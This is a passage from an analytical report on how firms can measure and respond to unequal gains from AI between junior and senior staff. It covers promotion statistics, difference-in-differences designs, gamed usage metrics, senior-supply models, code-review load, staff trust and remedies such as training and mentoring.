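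Another problem is that the firm may have money for only 18 new seniors a year, since it promoted 18 people in both years. If so, every extra promotion in software takes one from design, and the comparison would count the same three posts twice, once as software's gain and once as design's loss. Design juniors could be doing as well as before and still get fewer promotions because software juniors had improved.

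#### Adding more years

The easiest way to make the estimate more precise is to add data from earlier years, because the figures already exist. If design and software had both promoted 20% of their juniors in each of the three years before adoption, the interval would narrow to about −33 to +3. With three years of data both before and after adoption, and the same rates throughout, it would be about −28 to −2, which excludes zero.

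Those intervals are too narrow if the firm counts the same people several times. A junior who waits three years appears in three yearly figures, and whatever held them back in the first year probably still does in the third. Ranstam and colleagues describe the same mistake in studies that count a patient's two hips as two patients. The firm can avoid it by following each junior once, from the day they start, with a curve like the one above. Waiting three years for more data also has a drawback, because the juniors will be using different tools by then.

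Data from earlier years also show whether the two departments followed similar trends before adoption. According to *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Designs* (Egami and Yamauchi, 2021), these data can make the estimate more accurate and allow a looser assumption than strictly parallel trends. For example, if design promotions had already been falling by two a year, the firm could check whether they fell faster after adoption.

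But groups that followed similar trends in the past may not continue to do so. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examines how online consultations affected antibiotic prescribing. The usual test showed no sign of different trends before adoption. However, the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used the earlier data to allow for the groups steadily diverging.

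#### Staggering the rollout

A staggered rollout, in which teams get a tool at different times, lets the firm compare people with and without it in the same discipline and month. It also lets the firm partly check the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups' outcomes would have changed by the same amount without the tool. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that this assumption is untestable when everyone adopts at once.

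*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a large Chinese medical-device company that ordered about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month, then lowered the target to 100 three months later. Headquarters announced the lower target in a memo that some branches took as an order and others as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched immediately, some switched later, and 15 kept the old target until at least the end of the year. The paper compares employees in branches that had switched with employees in branches that had not. The lower target reduced queries by 29 a month per employee and raised sales by 7% among the salespeople for whom the paper has sales data.

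The branches chose when to switch, so the researchers checked whether this had distorted the results. Before switching, the branches had followed similar trends to the others, and neither their staff nor their earlier AI use predicted when they would switch. The researchers also shuffled the switching dates among the branches 1,000 times. The real effects were far larger than almost all of those from the shuffled dates, so they were unlikely to be a coincidence of timing.

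They also based their margins of error on branches instead of individuals, because people in one branch share managers and hear the same announcements. The sales result comes from only eight branches, so it is less certain than the fall in queries. The same caution applies to the firm of 240 because, if one committee decides all design promotions, a single strict chairperson could affect all 30 juniors.

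#### Drawing lots for the start dates

The firm can do better than the medical-device company by drawing lots to decide which teams start first. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that with random start dates, the standard difference-in-differences estimate is an unbiased measure of a weighted average effect, and its usual margin of error is, if anything, too wide. Everyone eventually gets the tool, so people have less reason to refuse than in an experiment that bans AI for half their work.

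Randomly assigning start dates removes bias, but there may still be too few promotions for a reliable comparison. Suppose 45 of the 90 juniors start using the tool in January and the other 45 a year later. At a promotion rate of 20%, each half would have about nine promotions, and the margin of error on the difference between their promotion rates would be about 17 percentage points either way. A year is also too short for a tool to have much effect on a promotion that usually takes three or more years.

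Random dates are more useful for measures that change quickly and exist for everyone, such as unassisted skill and review time. With 45 juniors in each half, the firm would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in test scores of 0.6 standard deviations. That is a large effect, although Shen and Tamkin found a larger one among programmers learning Trio. If the firm draws lots for whole teams instead of individuals, the effect will have to be even larger for the firm to have the same chance of detecting it.

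### How measurements go wrong

#### Usage counts taken for skill

A dashboard of AI use mostly shows how employees respond to being measured. At the medical-device company, the share of employees who had tried the assistant rose from 14.8% before the firm set a target to 59.1% three months later. Among users, 12% of monthly totals were exactly 200 queries and 95% were no higher than 220. Employees rushed to reach the target at the end of each month, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. When the firm lowered the target, these repeated and unrelated queries accounted for about 90% of the drop in use.

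Technology companies have had the same trouble with tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure and charge for use. Amazon ranked employees by their activity on an AI platform, and they began running pointless tasks to improve their scores, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026). Amazon shut the ranking down and has since told engineers that usage is not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. Behavioural psychologists in Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) advise employers to first choose the outcomes they want.

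Even accurate usage counts can misrepresent the gap between juniors and seniors, because an expert's instruction tends to make an agent do more work than a novice's does. If a novice needs several attempts to get what an expert gets in one, the novice will log more queries but the expert may use more tokens, and neither count measures how well they judge the result.

The counts also need to allow for absence. 虎嗅网 reports that 26 employees have sued Meta, alleging that it considered AI activity when choosing whom to lay off and kept counting it during medical and parental leave. If so, people on leave would have low scores for reasons unrelated to their ability.

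#### Self-reported time savings

Employees can say whether they like a tool, but they are poor judges of how much time it saves. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) describes a survey that asked people how long a one-day task would take them with AI. About 95% reported some gain. Seniors were more likely than other groups to report the largest saving, a 75% cut in time, but also to report no improvement. A firm that relied on such answers might conclude that its seniors gained most, although juniors' measured output rose more in the Copilot trials. The researchers warn that respondents may be too optimistic or give the answer they think people want.

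Satisfaction with a tool doesn't necessarily mean it saves much time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of engineers were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour.

Activity logs can check such answers, but they also have faults. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of developers said that AI had raised their productivity. The logs seemed consistent with this, as the number of characters typed grew by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among others. But typing is a questionable measure of productivity when developers use tools that write code for them. Hours are also difficult to record, because developers told METR that they often did unrelated work while waiting for an agent to finish.

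#### A group that changes under the average

A department that stops hiring can seem to have better juniors even though juniors with the same experience score no higher than before. Suppose first-year juniors in design score 50 on the unassisted test and all other juniors score 70, whether or not they use AI at work. With 10 first-years among its 30 juniors, the department averages 63. If it hires nobody for a year, it will have no first-years left and its average will rise to 70. Its promotion rate can rise for the same reason.

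The firm should therefore compare juniors who have been in the post for the same length of time. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab takes a similar precaution, following only the 25,000 firms that were present in its payroll data for all five years.

#### An average that hides opposite trends

The firm of 240 promoted 18 of its 90 juniors in both years, so a director who saw only the total would see no change. Gumpertz, Durodoye and colleagues (2017), in *Retention and promotion of women and underrepresented minority faculty*, found a real example of a total hiding a difference between groups at four US universities. Across the sciences and engineering combined, women and men hired as assistant professors since 2002 were about equally likely to leave without tenure, a permanent post. In engineering alone, 33% of women and 26% of men left without it, and the gap was widest in the fifth year,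 when 11% of women and 2% of men left.

Dividing people into ever smaller groups creates the opposite danger. At one of the universities, an estimated 50% of assistant professors from underrepresented minorities left without tenure, compared with 25% of others. But only eight people had left, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the previous intake, all six had stayed and received tenure. The firm should separate the disciplines it named at the start and divide no further.

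#### Promotion rules that change midway

Firms that adopt AI often change what they reward at the same time. 虎嗅网 reports that Meta told employees "AI-driven impact" would be a major part of their 2026 performance reviews. If the design department had begun asking candidates to prove which work was their own, that requirement could explain the fall from six promotions to three, even if the juniors were as good as before.

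The firm should record the date of every such change and, if possible, keep the old rules for the main comparison. Otherwise, it can remove the names and dates from last year's cases and ask the committee to judge them again under the new rules. If the committee now approves only three of the six designers it promoted last year, the new rules probably explain much of the fall.

### Small groups and the law on monitoring staff

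The firm's most important figure, three promotions among 30 design juniors, also creates a privacy problem because everyone in the department knows who the three are. Publishing their average pay or test score would reveal something close to personal data. Gumpertz and colleagues agreed not to publish data on groups of fewer than five people. The firm could adopt the same rule and publish three-year totals for design, while a small team keeps the yearly counts.

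Hiding a number is not enough if readers can work it out from other figures. Gumpertz and colleagues report that "fewer than five" minority academics left one university without tenure. But they also report that the university hired 37, of whom 20 received tenure and 14 were still waiting, so the number must be three. The firm should check each table for this and hide a second figure or merge two groups where necessary.

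In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to usage logs and test scores that the firm can link to a person. The firm needs a legal basis for collecting them, must tell employees what it collects and why, and may collect only what that purpose requires. Employees' consent is usually a weak basis because few feel free to refuse their employer. The firm will often have to formally assess the risks before it starts systematic monitoring. If it says it is collecting test scores to compare groups, it should not later use them to decide promotions. The United Kingdom has similar rules. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technology that can monitor staff.

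The EU's AI Act adds obligations for high-risk AI systems, which include those that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal, or to monitor and evaluate performance. A 2026 amendment postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026. Employers will then have to inform workers before using such a system on them. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work. Software that scores each junior's potential from their activity is probably an AI system, but a spreadsheet that calculates promotion rates isn't.

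The United States has no general federal law on workplace monitoring. Federal law restricts the interception of electronic communications, but employers have wide exceptions for business purposes and consent. Some states go further, such as New York, which requires employers that monitor email, telephone or internet use to give new employees written notice. Anti-discrimination and leave laws may also apply if a usage score penalises people for illness or parental leave, as the employees suing Meta allege.

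## When a gap becomes a risk to the organisation

An unequal gain from AI becomes a risk when it weakens something the organisation depends on. Suppose AI saves a studio's senior designers five hours a week and its junior designers one hour. The studio loses nothing if the seniors use the time for better work and the juniors still learn the job. But if the seniors save that time by giving an agent the work juniors used to learn from, the studio may run short of seniors in five years. A narrowing gap can also be a risk, for example when juniors catch up in output but give seniors more work to check.

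### The supply of future seniors

The software department of the 240-person firm has 100 seniors and 60 juniors. Suppose 8 seniors leave each year and the firm promotes 20% of its juniors. That gives it 12 new seniors, so senior headcount rises by 4. If the firm halves the junior pool and promotes the same share, it gets only 6 new seniors, 2 fewer than it loses.

| Juniors | Promotion rate | New seniors a year | Seniors leaving | Change |
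|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| 55 | 20% | 11 | 8 | +3 |
| 40 | 20% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 30 | 20% | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 30 | 27% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 60 | 20% | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The second row shows a cut of about 9%, the average fall in junior employment that Hosseini and Lichtinger found at firms that adopted AI. This firm could absorb a cut of that size easily. It could even lose a third of its junior posts before it stopped replacing its seniors. The design department may be in more trouble, although nobody has cut its junior posts. It promoted only three of its 30 juniors last year, and if 4 of its 50 seniors leave each year, it is already one short. (One bad year may be chance.)

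A shortage of seniors takes years to appear. Suppose the software department hires no juniors for two years, and 10% of its juniors also leave for other employers each year. In the first year it promotes 12 juniors, loses 6 and has 42 left. In the second it promotes 8, loses 4 and has 30 left. Over the same two years it gains 20 seniors and loses 16, which takes it from 100 to 104. If it then keeps the junior pool at 30, the number of seniors doesn't drop below 100 until the fifth year, so a director who watched only that number would see nothing wrong for four years.

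Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, built an economic model on the same flows. In the long run, the number of seniors holds steady when

juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave ÷ share of juniors who become seniors

For the software department this is 8% ÷ 20%, or 0.4 juniors per senior, which gives the 40 juniors in the table's third row. Productivity does not appear in the formula, so in the model, AI that only makes people more productive may lead firms to freeze junior hiring for a while, but they eventually return to the old ratio. AI that helps juniors learn faster lowers the ratio permanently. If the department could promote 40% of its juniors each year instead of 20%, it would need only 20 of them.

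Halving the junior pool is therefore safe if the remaining juniors are ready for promotion sooner, but experiments suggest that AI speeds up learning for some people and replaces it for others. The firm can also raise its promotion rate by lowering its standards. That would balance the table, but it wouldn't produce anyone able to do a senior's job.

The return to the old ratio can be uneven. After a large enough change, firms in the model stop hiring juniors, run short of seniors a few years later, hire too many juniors to compensate and end up with too many seniors. Friebel and colleagues call the people who start their careers during the hiring freeze a "lost cohort", while the next cohort benefits from the shortage of seniors.

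### Why a firm may stop training people it will need

Rivals can hire away the people a firm trains, so firms have always had a reason not to teach skills that are useful elsewhere. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms get round this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has much less to offer in return for training.

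#### When training still pays

Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo model this exchange in *Training in the Age of AI*. AI makes simple work less valuable, so a beginner can contribute less. But it can also make a fully trained person more productive, so there is more to gain by training one. Garicano and Rayo compare the two effects with an "expertise leverage ratio":

output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

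According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), a firm could estimate the ratio of what a highly trained employee produces with AI to what AI produces alone. If that ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

Suppose a trained lawyer with AI produces work worth $900 an hour and AI alone produces work worth $300. The ratio is 3, which is high enough to guarantee that training is worthwhile. A better AI then raises both figures, to $1,000 and $500, but the ratio falls to 2, which is too low for that guarantee. Training may still be worthwhile below the threshold, but seniors then have less knowledge that AI lacks, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it altogether.

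The threshold comes from theory, not from data on firms. It assumes that juniors cannot pay for their training in advance or credibly promise to pay later.

#### Who juniors learn from

A firm can damage its future expertise even if it keeps every junior. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which juniors learn the skills of the expert they work for and later pass them on to their own juniors. The best experts therefore matter most, because each can train several successors.

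When AI takes over some junior tasks, each expert needs fewer juniors. Those whom the best experts no longer need go to work for less skilled ones and learn less. Ide calculates the effect on total output as

output with automation ÷ output without = (m ÷ h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/n)^(θ − 1) × (1 − Δ/n)^(θt)

where n is the number of juniors per expert at the start, Δ is how many of them AI replaces, m ÷ h is how much better AI does a task than a junior, θ reflects how unequal experts' skills are, and t is the number of periods since the change. The first term is the gain from AI doing the tasks better. The second is a further gain, because the juniors who move allow more experts to produce. The third is the loss as the best methods spread more slowly, and it grows over time.

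With Ide's illustrative values (n = 1.7, Δ = 0.5, m ÷ h = 2 and θ = 0.5), the ratio changes as follows.

| Periods after automation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with no automation | 1.68 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Ide's discount rate implies that each period lasts about ten years, so in this example automation produces gains for roughly three decades before it causes any losses. The example shows why few managers would hesitate to automate, though its numbers are not a forecast.

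In the model, experts automate more than is good for the economy as a whole. Juniors would be willing to pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings, cannot borrow against skills they don't yet have, and cannot be paid a wage below zero. The best experts therefore ignore part of the value of the training they provide when deciding how much to automate.

AI could also have the opposite effect. Suppose an engineer used to run one project with four juniors, and AI reduces the number of juniors needed per project to three. If AI also saves the engineer enough time to run two projects, six juniors now learn from that engineer instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful effect better, but acknowledges that nobody has systematically tracked where displaced juniors go. The best support for the mechanism comes from a study outside AI, by Oyer, which Ide cites. It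 found that economists who graduated when academic jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions and were still less productive in research years later.

For the firm of 240, counting juniors is therefore not enough. If its ten best engineers switch to AI agents and their juniors move to weaker mentors, the department will still have 60 juniors and may still promote 12 a year, but the new seniors will know less.

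#### Why one firm's saving can affect the others

Suppose ten firms like this one recruit in the same city, and every senior who leaves them retires or changes profession. Together they need 80 new seniors a year and train 120. If one firm halves its junior pool, the number trained falls to 114, and that firm can easily hire the two seniors it lacks. If all ten do the same, they train 60, and together they will be 20 short every year no matter how much they pay to hire from each other.

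Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, compares cutting entry-level jobs to overgrazing shared land. A firm that cuts an entry-level job keeps the whole saving, but every firm that hires from the profession shares the damage. The damage is harder to see than overgrazing because today's experts still work as well as ever. Lovett presents this as a prediction, not as something that has already happened to any profession. It applies best where people learn mainly by doing office work that AI can do, so nursing and the building trades are less vulnerable. Shared resources don't always collapse, and many communities have managed fisheries and forests successfully by agreeing on rules.

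### Review load

Unequal gains can cause trouble much sooner through the seniors who check other people's work. Suppose a reviewer can handle 20 items a week. In a simple queue, where items arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average time from submission to completed review is

turnaround in weeks = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

| Items arriving each week | Share of capacity | Average turnaround | Average number of unfinished items |
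|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75% | 0.2 weeks (one working day) | 3 |
| 17 | 85% | 0.33 weeks | 6 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 week | 19 |
| 20 or more | 100% or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

When arrivals rise from 15 to 19, the reviewer has 27% more work but people wait five times as long. An increase of that size is realistic, since developers in the Copilot trials submitted 26% more pull requests. Turnaround also rises to a week if arrivals stay at 15 but larger or more confusing submissions reduce the reviewer's capacity from 20 items to 16.

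A shortage of seniors makes work wait longer for review. If the software department goes from 100 seniors to 90 and the amount of reviewing stays the same, a senior who used to get 17 items a week will get about 19, and the average wait will rise from under two working days to four and a half.

#### Evidence from companies

Developers surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected AI to give them more code to review, and a year later many developers say it has. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August. Since their colleagues began writing code with AI, 56% had found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% had found it easier. The table shows how often developers now run into particular problems, compared with before.

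| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

The last row is an improvement, probably because AI is good at writing descriptions. The third row is the most worrying for a company. Real reviewers deal with a growing queue by reading less carefully, so the result is missed faults rather than the endless delay the formula assumes. One developer told the researchers that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs".

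The extra load may also mean that fewer people become seniors, because reviewing is one of the ways seniors teach. In the survey, 62% agreed that reviews had become less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One developer who used to teach engineers through reviews now felt like a messenger between AI models.

Newman and colleagues did not report the answers by seniority, so their survey shows that reviewers have more work but not that the burden has shifted to senior developers. The developers they interviewed had a median of 14 years' experience, and the researchers chose most of them because they reviewed so much. Only 9% of those invited took the survey, and people who were fed up with reviewing may have been more willing to answer.

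#### Evidence from open-source projects

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) separated experienced developers from others in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. They studied Microsoft-owned open-source projects after GitHub Copilot was first released in June 2021. Copilot initially supported only some programming languages, so they used difference-in-differences to compare projects in those languages with projects in others.

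The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Submissions also needed slightly more correction. The core developers, who look after the projects, reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer commits of their own.

Extra reviewing alone probably cannot explain such a large fall. If a core developer spent 10 hours a week on reviews and 20 on coding, 6.5% more reviews of the same length would add about 40 minutes, but a 19% fall in coding would remove nearly four hours. Each review may have become much longer, or something else may have changed in those projects. The result also comes from an early autocomplete tool, and other GitHub research found that experienced developers gained more from AI than beginners. It is good evidence that work can shift towards reviewers, but weak evidence of how much of a senior's week the extra reviewing takes up in a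 company today.

#### Whether AI can do the reviewing

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* reports that AI reviewers eased the load on people who maintain open-source projects. But more pull requests then failed, and after a few months of initial enthusiasm, contributors submitted fewer pull requests than in comparable projects without an AI reviewer.

In the company survey, 82% of developers had used AI for reviewing. Most said it made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), yet those who had used it found it slightly harder to keep up than those who had not. Overloaded developers are probably more likely to try AI, so this doesn't show that AI reviewing makes it harder to keep up, but it does suggest that a firm shouldn't rely on AI alone to clear the review queue.

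### Trust and departures

Leaders may misjudge how staff feel about AI because their own experience of it is better. In a Boston Consulting Group survey, 76% of executives thought their employees were enthusiastic about AI, but only 31% of employees were. Keum and Wang (2026) cite that survey in *Positional Technology* and examine the same divide using 12 million reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people anonymously describe the pros and cons of their employer. The reviews cover about 772,000 US firms between 2008 and 2026, with more than 4 million written since 2021. Keum and Wang used job titles and other information to sort reviewers into seven levels, from entry-level to senior executive.

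The dataset is large enough to compare people at different levels in the same firm, year and occupation. A difference between a junior and a senior accountant at one company in 2025 therefore cannot come from accountants using more AI than cooks, or from that company having a bad year. Even in this comparison, more senior people mentioned AI more often. In a somewhat looser comparison, seniority was more than twice as strongly linked to mentions of AI among the pros as to mentions among the cons.

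When writing about AI, senior staff tended to connect it with strategy and innovation, while juniors tended to connect it with careers, skills and relationships at work. People who mentioned AI generally gave their employers lower ratings for leadership, career opportunities, pay and culture, but this pattern weakened or reversed among more senior staff. Where executives had mentioned AI more over the previous three years, staff below them rated leadership and culture lower.

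Keum and Wang attribute the divide to who controls the technology. Seniors decide how the firm uses AI and can benefit whether it helps juniors or replaces them. Juniors gain only if AI helps with their own work and the firm shares the benefit. But seniors and juniors in the same occupation also do different tasks, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of control from the effect of tasks. The results for tone and ratings use looser controls. Even in 2026, only 0.91% of comments mentioned AI, so the results reflect the views of people who chose to mention it.

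The pattern also changed among former employees. Those who had held senior posts were more likely than juniors to mention AI, but seniority was linked more strongly to mentioning it as a con than as a pro. This doesn't mean AI drove them out, but a firm that asks only its current seniors about AI may hear too favourable an account.

#### People who leave

An October 2026 survey suggests that some technical staff are leaving their jobs because of AI. SThree's *Scientists and engineers leaving jobs that AI has changed "beyond recognition"* reports on 4,126 employees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in five countries. In the previous year, 16% had seen colleagues leave after AI changed their work "beyond recognition". When asked a further question, 14% said they had seen people leave for AI-related reasons linked to reduced career progression, and 13% because of unsustainable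 workloads. About a third said seniors were doing work that juniors used to do.

The 16% is the share of respondents who reported seeing a colleague leave for this reason, not the share of employees who left, and several respondents may have seen the same person leave. If each respondent would notice any of 20 colleagues leaving, 16% could have seen such a departure even if fewer than one employee in 100 had left for that reason. Respondents were also guessing at other people's motives, and SThree is a staffing company that benefits when employers worry about losing specialists.

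Other evidence suggests many technical staff are staying where they are. A week earlier, Shepherd (2026), in *Tech workers are 'job hugging', ISACA warns, as AI reshapes their roles*, reported an IT professional association's warning that staff were holding on to their jobs while considering moves. This could make a firm's position look better than it is. If only 5 seniors leave the software department in a cautious year, 30 juniors are enough to replace them. If 12 leave once other firms start hiring again, even the original 60 juniors will only just be enough.

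Tiredness may matter as much as fear of losing a job. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) found that about half of tech workers felt AI had made them more capable, and the other half felt shaken by it. The share with at least moderate burnout rose from 44.7% in 2025 to 54.7% in 2026, according to Huxiu's summary of the survey, *科技从业者情绪调查* (2026). Designers and researchers were the most anxious. Respondents most feared having to do more work for the same pay. The survey cannot show that AI caused the rise in burnout, and different people may have answered each year.

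Low morale becomes a risk to the firm when it affects people the firm cannot easily replace. A product could stop if the only two engineers who understand the payment system resign, whereas ten unhappy engineers spread across a large department may do little damage. SThree found that 45% of respondents' organisations had struggled to replace specialists in the past year, though not necessarily ones who left because of AI.

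### Whether the firm can hire seniors from outside

A firm that trains too few seniors can recruit them from outside, and for a single firm this is a strong objection. After halving its junior pool, the software department is short of only two seniors a year. Suppose each outside recruit costs an extra 50,000 dollars in fees and lost time, and each junior costs 70,000 dollars a year. The firm then spends an extra 100,000 dollars a year on recruitment and saves 2.1 million on juniors. Even if AI does only part of the juniors' work, the firm may save money overall.

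A plan to hire fewer juniors now and recruit experienced people later fails if the other firms in the city do the same, because the recruits won't exist. It also assumes that an outsider is as good as someone the firm trained. In a version of the model by Friebel and colleagues, seniors who rose inside the firm are more productive because they know how it works, so a gap in junior hiring reduces the firm's value. A web agency that uses standard tools faces less risk from this than a bank whose systems are 30 years old. The bank could check how long its last few outside hires took to be able to safely review other people's work.

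### Whether unequal gains are simply efficient

If seniors gain more from a tool, giving it to them first produces the most work for the money. Nothing in the evidence suggests that a firm should hold seniors back to keep the gap small. A widening gap in output is harmless if juniors are still learning, reviewers can keep up with the work, and people want to stay at the firm.

But efficiency depends on whether the firm counts reviewers' extra hours, and on how far ahead it plans. In Ide's model, automating junior work reduces welfare only if people give enough weight to the future. A start-up with 18 months of funding can reasonably ignore a shortage of senior staff in 2031, but a hospital or an engineering firm that maintains bridges cannot.

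A decision can also be efficient for a firm but wasteful for its profession. If half of a firm's trainees leave for rivals, the firm pays for all the training but keeps only half the benefit, so a leader who cuts training has judged the firm's interests correctly. The loss falls mainly on other employers and on people who never got the job.

### Whether AI will do senior work before today's juniors are ready

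If a firm promotes 20% of its juniors each year, they wait five years on average, so someone who starts in January 2027 will typically become a senior around the start of 2032. If AI can do a senior's job by then, the firm may not need the successors it is training.

In late 2026, forecasts of AI progress differ by more than a decade. Some AI researchers and company leaders expect AI to match human experts within a few years, while others think fully automating experts' work is more likely to take until about 2040. The table shows what each forecast would mean for the software department if it stopped hiring juniors for two years from January 2027 and then kept the pool at 30, as in the earlier example.

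| AI can reliably do senior work by the end of | Seniors left by then | What it means for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 102 | No shortage ever appears |
| 2033 | 94 | A small shortage that outside hiring could probably cover |
| 2040 | 80 | The firm has lost a fifth of its seniors |

If the early forecasts are right, the cut does not harm succession, but the firm would have bigger problems because its customers could use the same AI instead of hiring the firm. If the late forecasts are right, the firm will have spent about ten years with too few seniors, and those who remain will have had more to review.

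AI that matches experts in tests may still not be able to replace them at work. It might produce a better structural design than a senior engineer, but the law, the insurer or the client may still require a person to approve it, and that person has to know enough to recognise a bad design. In the argument about shared expertise, Lovett assumes that AI will continue to need this kind of oversight, and acknowledges that the problem would change if AI became fully reliable without it.

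The forecasts differ too much for a firm to rely on just one, and training too few juniors takes longer to correct than training too many. A firm with too many juniors can stop hiring them the next year, and will have had some useful work from them in the meantime. If it has trained too few, it can start hiring again the next year, but it will wait about five more years for those hires to become seniors.

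## Choosing a response and checking that it works

A remedy for one cause of a gap rarely helps with another. AI training won't help a junior designer whose promotion committee counts only finished layouts, and a mentor can't make up for a tool the firm has blocked. The table lists what a firm might find in its own records, with a likely cause and a remedy to try first for each.

| What the firm finds | Likely cause | Remedy to try first | Sign that it is working |
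|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors use AI less than seniors, or for fewer kinds of task | Unequal access or skill | The same tools for everyone, with encouragement and training | Juniors use AI for more of their work and quality holds up |
| Juniors produce more but score no better without AI | Lost practice | Reviews in which they explain their work, and exercises without AI | Scores without AI rise |
| Juniors whom few seniors know wait longest for promotion | Weak networks | Assigned mentors | More seniors can describe each junior's work |
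| The committee rejects juniors who are as good as those it used to promote | Unfair promotion rules | Credit for judgement, review and teaching, with separate standards for design | Decisions match blind ratings of the work |
| Finished work waits longer for review | Too much unchecked work | A limit on each person's open submissions | Waiting times fall |
| Promotions fall as much in jobs that AI barely affects | Probably not AI | Look at lost clients and the number of senior posts | Depends on the cause |

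### Unequal access or skill

Employers' encouragement seems to matter at least as much as the tool itself. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, marketing and law. The survey covered whether employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a business version or offered training.

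| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% |
| Business chatbot only | 57% |
| Training only | 69% |
| Encouragement only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use was 7% where employers did none of these things, 18% with encouragement alone and 28% with all three.

These figures don't prove that training caused the use. Some employers may offer training because their staff already use chatbots, and firms that encourage AI also tend to be younger and more productive. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers of similar age and experience in the same occupation, and the pattern held when they also adjusted for differences between firms and in the tasks people do. But they call the comparison descriptive, and they couldn't adjust for everything, such as a manager who loves new technology and hires people who do too.

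Users whose employers provided training or a business chatbot but didn't encourage them to use AI reported smaller benefits. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some of these programmes aim to prevent misuse, not to speed up work. The programmes may also lower the average by attracting new users who benefit less. Suppose four keen users each save 60 minutes a day, and training persuades four colleagues to start, who each save 20 minutes. The average saving among users drops from 60 minutes to 40, although nobody is worse off.

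For the firm of 240 people, this remedy would mean giving juniors and seniors the same tools on the same day, stating in writing which uses and data it allows, and training people on their own work. The training could cover two skills that *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) says users need, which are giving precise instructions and checking the output for accuracy, bias and relevance. Four hours of training for each of the 90 juniors would take 360 working hours, in addition to the price of the tools. The firm should also expect more checking, since 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers in Denmark described were quality review or compliance.

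#### When training prescribes too much

A firm can make AI less useful by dictating how people work with it. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) studied 194 pairs of employees at the clothing retailer Gap, who had half an hour to write a one-page plan. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot. Half the pairs worked as they liked, while the others had to meet by video, talk the plan through and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript.

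Each group had 97 pairs. Of those who worked freely, 93 produced a plan, compared with 71 of those who had to follow the procedure. The free pairs' plans scored an average of 15.6 out of 22, and the other pairs' plans averaged 10.7. Many pairs in the procedure group never managed to hold the required meeting. The free pairs worked in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the AI that marked the plans favoured longer ones, so the true difference in quality may be smaller. Farach and colleagues estimate that neither problem explains the whole difference.

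The employees then worked alone on a second task. Those who had learned to treat Copilot as a thinking partner scored 18.1 out of 20, and those who had taken an ordinary course on its features scored 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About two-thirds of the answers got full marks, so the task was too easy to show which course was better.

Encouragement can also go too far if it becomes a usage target, which employees can meet with pointless queries. Top performers at Alibaba became slower with AI, and Ni and colleagues advise firms to consider employees' existing performance when introducing an assistant.

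### Lost practice

#### Reviews in which juniors explain their work

A consulting firm studied by Anne-Sophie Mayer, a professor of digital work, now holds mid-project reviews in which junior consultants explain how they reached their results. According to LMU Munich School of Management's *Starting a career with AI* (2026), the reviews are meant to stop juniors from simply copying AI output. Polished documents can contain wrong or invented figures, and managers often cannot tell how a junior produced them. The firm also teaches basic skills and is developing its own language models, which must cite sources and show how they reached an answer. *Starting a career with AI* does not report whether the juniors learned more as a result.

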